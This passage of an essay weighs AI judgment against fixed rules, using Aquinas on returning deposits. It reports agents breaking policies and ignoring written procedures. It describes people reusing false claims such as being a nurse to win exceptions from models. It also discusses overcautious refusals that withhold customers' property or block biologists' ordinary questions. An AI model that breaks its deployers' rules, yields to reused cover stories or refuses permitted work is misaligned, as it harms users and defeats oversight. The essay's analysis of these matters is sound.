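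Experiments could overturn the first claim, because it is limited by the word "currently". If replicating discernment means giving the answers that sensible people give, the trained Gemini model had made some progress towards it in ten simple scenarios. By that standard, six of the 12 models in the office tests plainly had not, since they broke half or more of the rules in documents even with no push to finish. The second claim does not depend on test scores, because it concerns freedom and responsibility. Aquinas counts prudence among the virtues, and a virtue requires wanting the right things as well as judging correctly, so on that view a model could answer every question about returning a sword correctly and still not be prudent.

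A reader who rejects this account of virtue may still accept its practical consequence. The Vatican holds that people who design or use AI systems remain responsible for what they delegate to them. On that view, a storage company that lets a model decide when to return stored goods is like a keeper who leaves written instructions at the door and goes out. If the model returns a weapon to an attacker, the company cannot excuse itself by saying the model judged the case. It has to decide beforehand which cases the model may settle and which must wait for a person.

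### What the keeper sees and the model does not

A model often has the general principles that Aquinas's prudent person needs, but not the particular facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents that could not see the information that made an action forbidden. The agents broke the policy in 95.3 per cent of the risky cases. Writing the policy into their instructions reduced this to 40.7 per cent, or 122 of 300 cases. An agent may have a rule against sending out a certain kind of record but no way to tell that a particular file is one.

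Other people's purposes are even harder to see. The person holding the deposit may have known the owner for years and can check whether there is an army outside. A model usually has only what the user has typed, and a madman or an invader can type the same words as anyone else.

Liars also learn which claims will persuade a model to make an exception. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a model for something risky, that 10 of them mean harm, and that 495 of the other 990 truthfully say they are nurses. At first only one of the 10 dangerous people also claims to be a nurse, so 1 in 496 of those who make the claim is dangerous. Once the trick becomes known and all 10 use it, the figure rises to 10 in 505, or about 2 per cent, which is twice the rate among the whole thousand. Nurses may still deserve the exception, but saying "I am a nurse" has become a slight reason for suspicion. People lie to human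 keepers too, but a story that fools one keeper may not fool another, whereas a story that works on a model can be reused in any number of conversations.

A model's answer to one person is in effect its answer to everyone who sends a similar message. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best for the whole group. They say it should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to do serious harm. This policy differs sharply from Aquinas's advice to think well of a neighbour even at the risk of being deceived, since Claude would knowingly turn away many honest people because of a few others.

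Aquinas allowed precautions that imply no bad opinion of anyone, and a refusal can be one of those. How much harm it does depends on what the model controls. Aquinas objected to delay in returning goods because it stops owners using what is theirs. Someone whom a chatbot refuses to advise has lost nothing, and can usually ask elsewhere. But an agent that manages a customer's savings or files is in the keeper's position, and if it wrongly refuses to release them, it does the customer the injury Aquinas described. So a policy of refusing whole groups is easier to defend when they ask for dangerous advice than when they ask for their own property.

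### The case for fixed rules

A language model deals with many people, so its developer has reasons to want fixed rules that a person holding a deposit does not have. Customers can plan around a rule if they know the model will apply it the same way tomorrow, and outsiders can check whether the model followed it. Lee and colleagues could count violations with ordinary software because the agent in each scenario either changed a protected item or left it alone. Pattison and colleagues needed a second language model to judge the answers, and people to check its judgments.

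Broad principles can help hold a company to account. Yuval Shany thinks Claude's constitution makes a real contribution to transparency, even though much of it consists of principles rather than clear-cut rules (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). For instance, it ranks priorities and gives examples of decisions. But two careful auditors who read it would be much more likely to disagree about whether a particular answer showed good judgment than about whether a payment had two signatures.

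Fixed rules also protect a model from being persuaded by false stories. If it will never help with a biological weapon, it doesn't have to work out whether the person asking is really a vaccine researcher, and nobody gains by inventing a better excuse. A model can follow several such rules at once because it can obey them all by declining, as Finnis pointed out about prohibitions in general. "Return deposits" would not be safe as a fixed rule, since a model that always obeyed it would return weapons to an invader.

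A fixed rule still needs judgment in borderline cases. Somebody has to decide which questions about viruses count as help with a weapon, and if a model counts too many, it will refuse biologists' ordinary research questions. Writing a rule down also doesn't ensure that a model follows it, since the agents copied out the procedure and then ignored it. Where a rule matters enough to be fixed, it may be safer to build it into the surrounding software, so that a payment with only one signature does not go through. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* likewise concludes that putting a policy in the instructions cannot replace checks against the actual records.

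The best rules to put beyond a model's discretion are those where a wrong exception does lasting harm and a wrong refusal does little. A storage company might let a model release blankets and cooking pots on its own judgment, but have the weapons cabinet open only for a member of staff. Most people collecting a sword would lose an hour waiting. The model could still recommend a release or warn that something seemed wrong, but a person who could see the owner would decide. Aquinas allowed the guards of a besieged city to open its gates on their own judgment when there was no time to ask anyone, and a company that locks the cabinet prevents the model from making a similar exception in an emergency.
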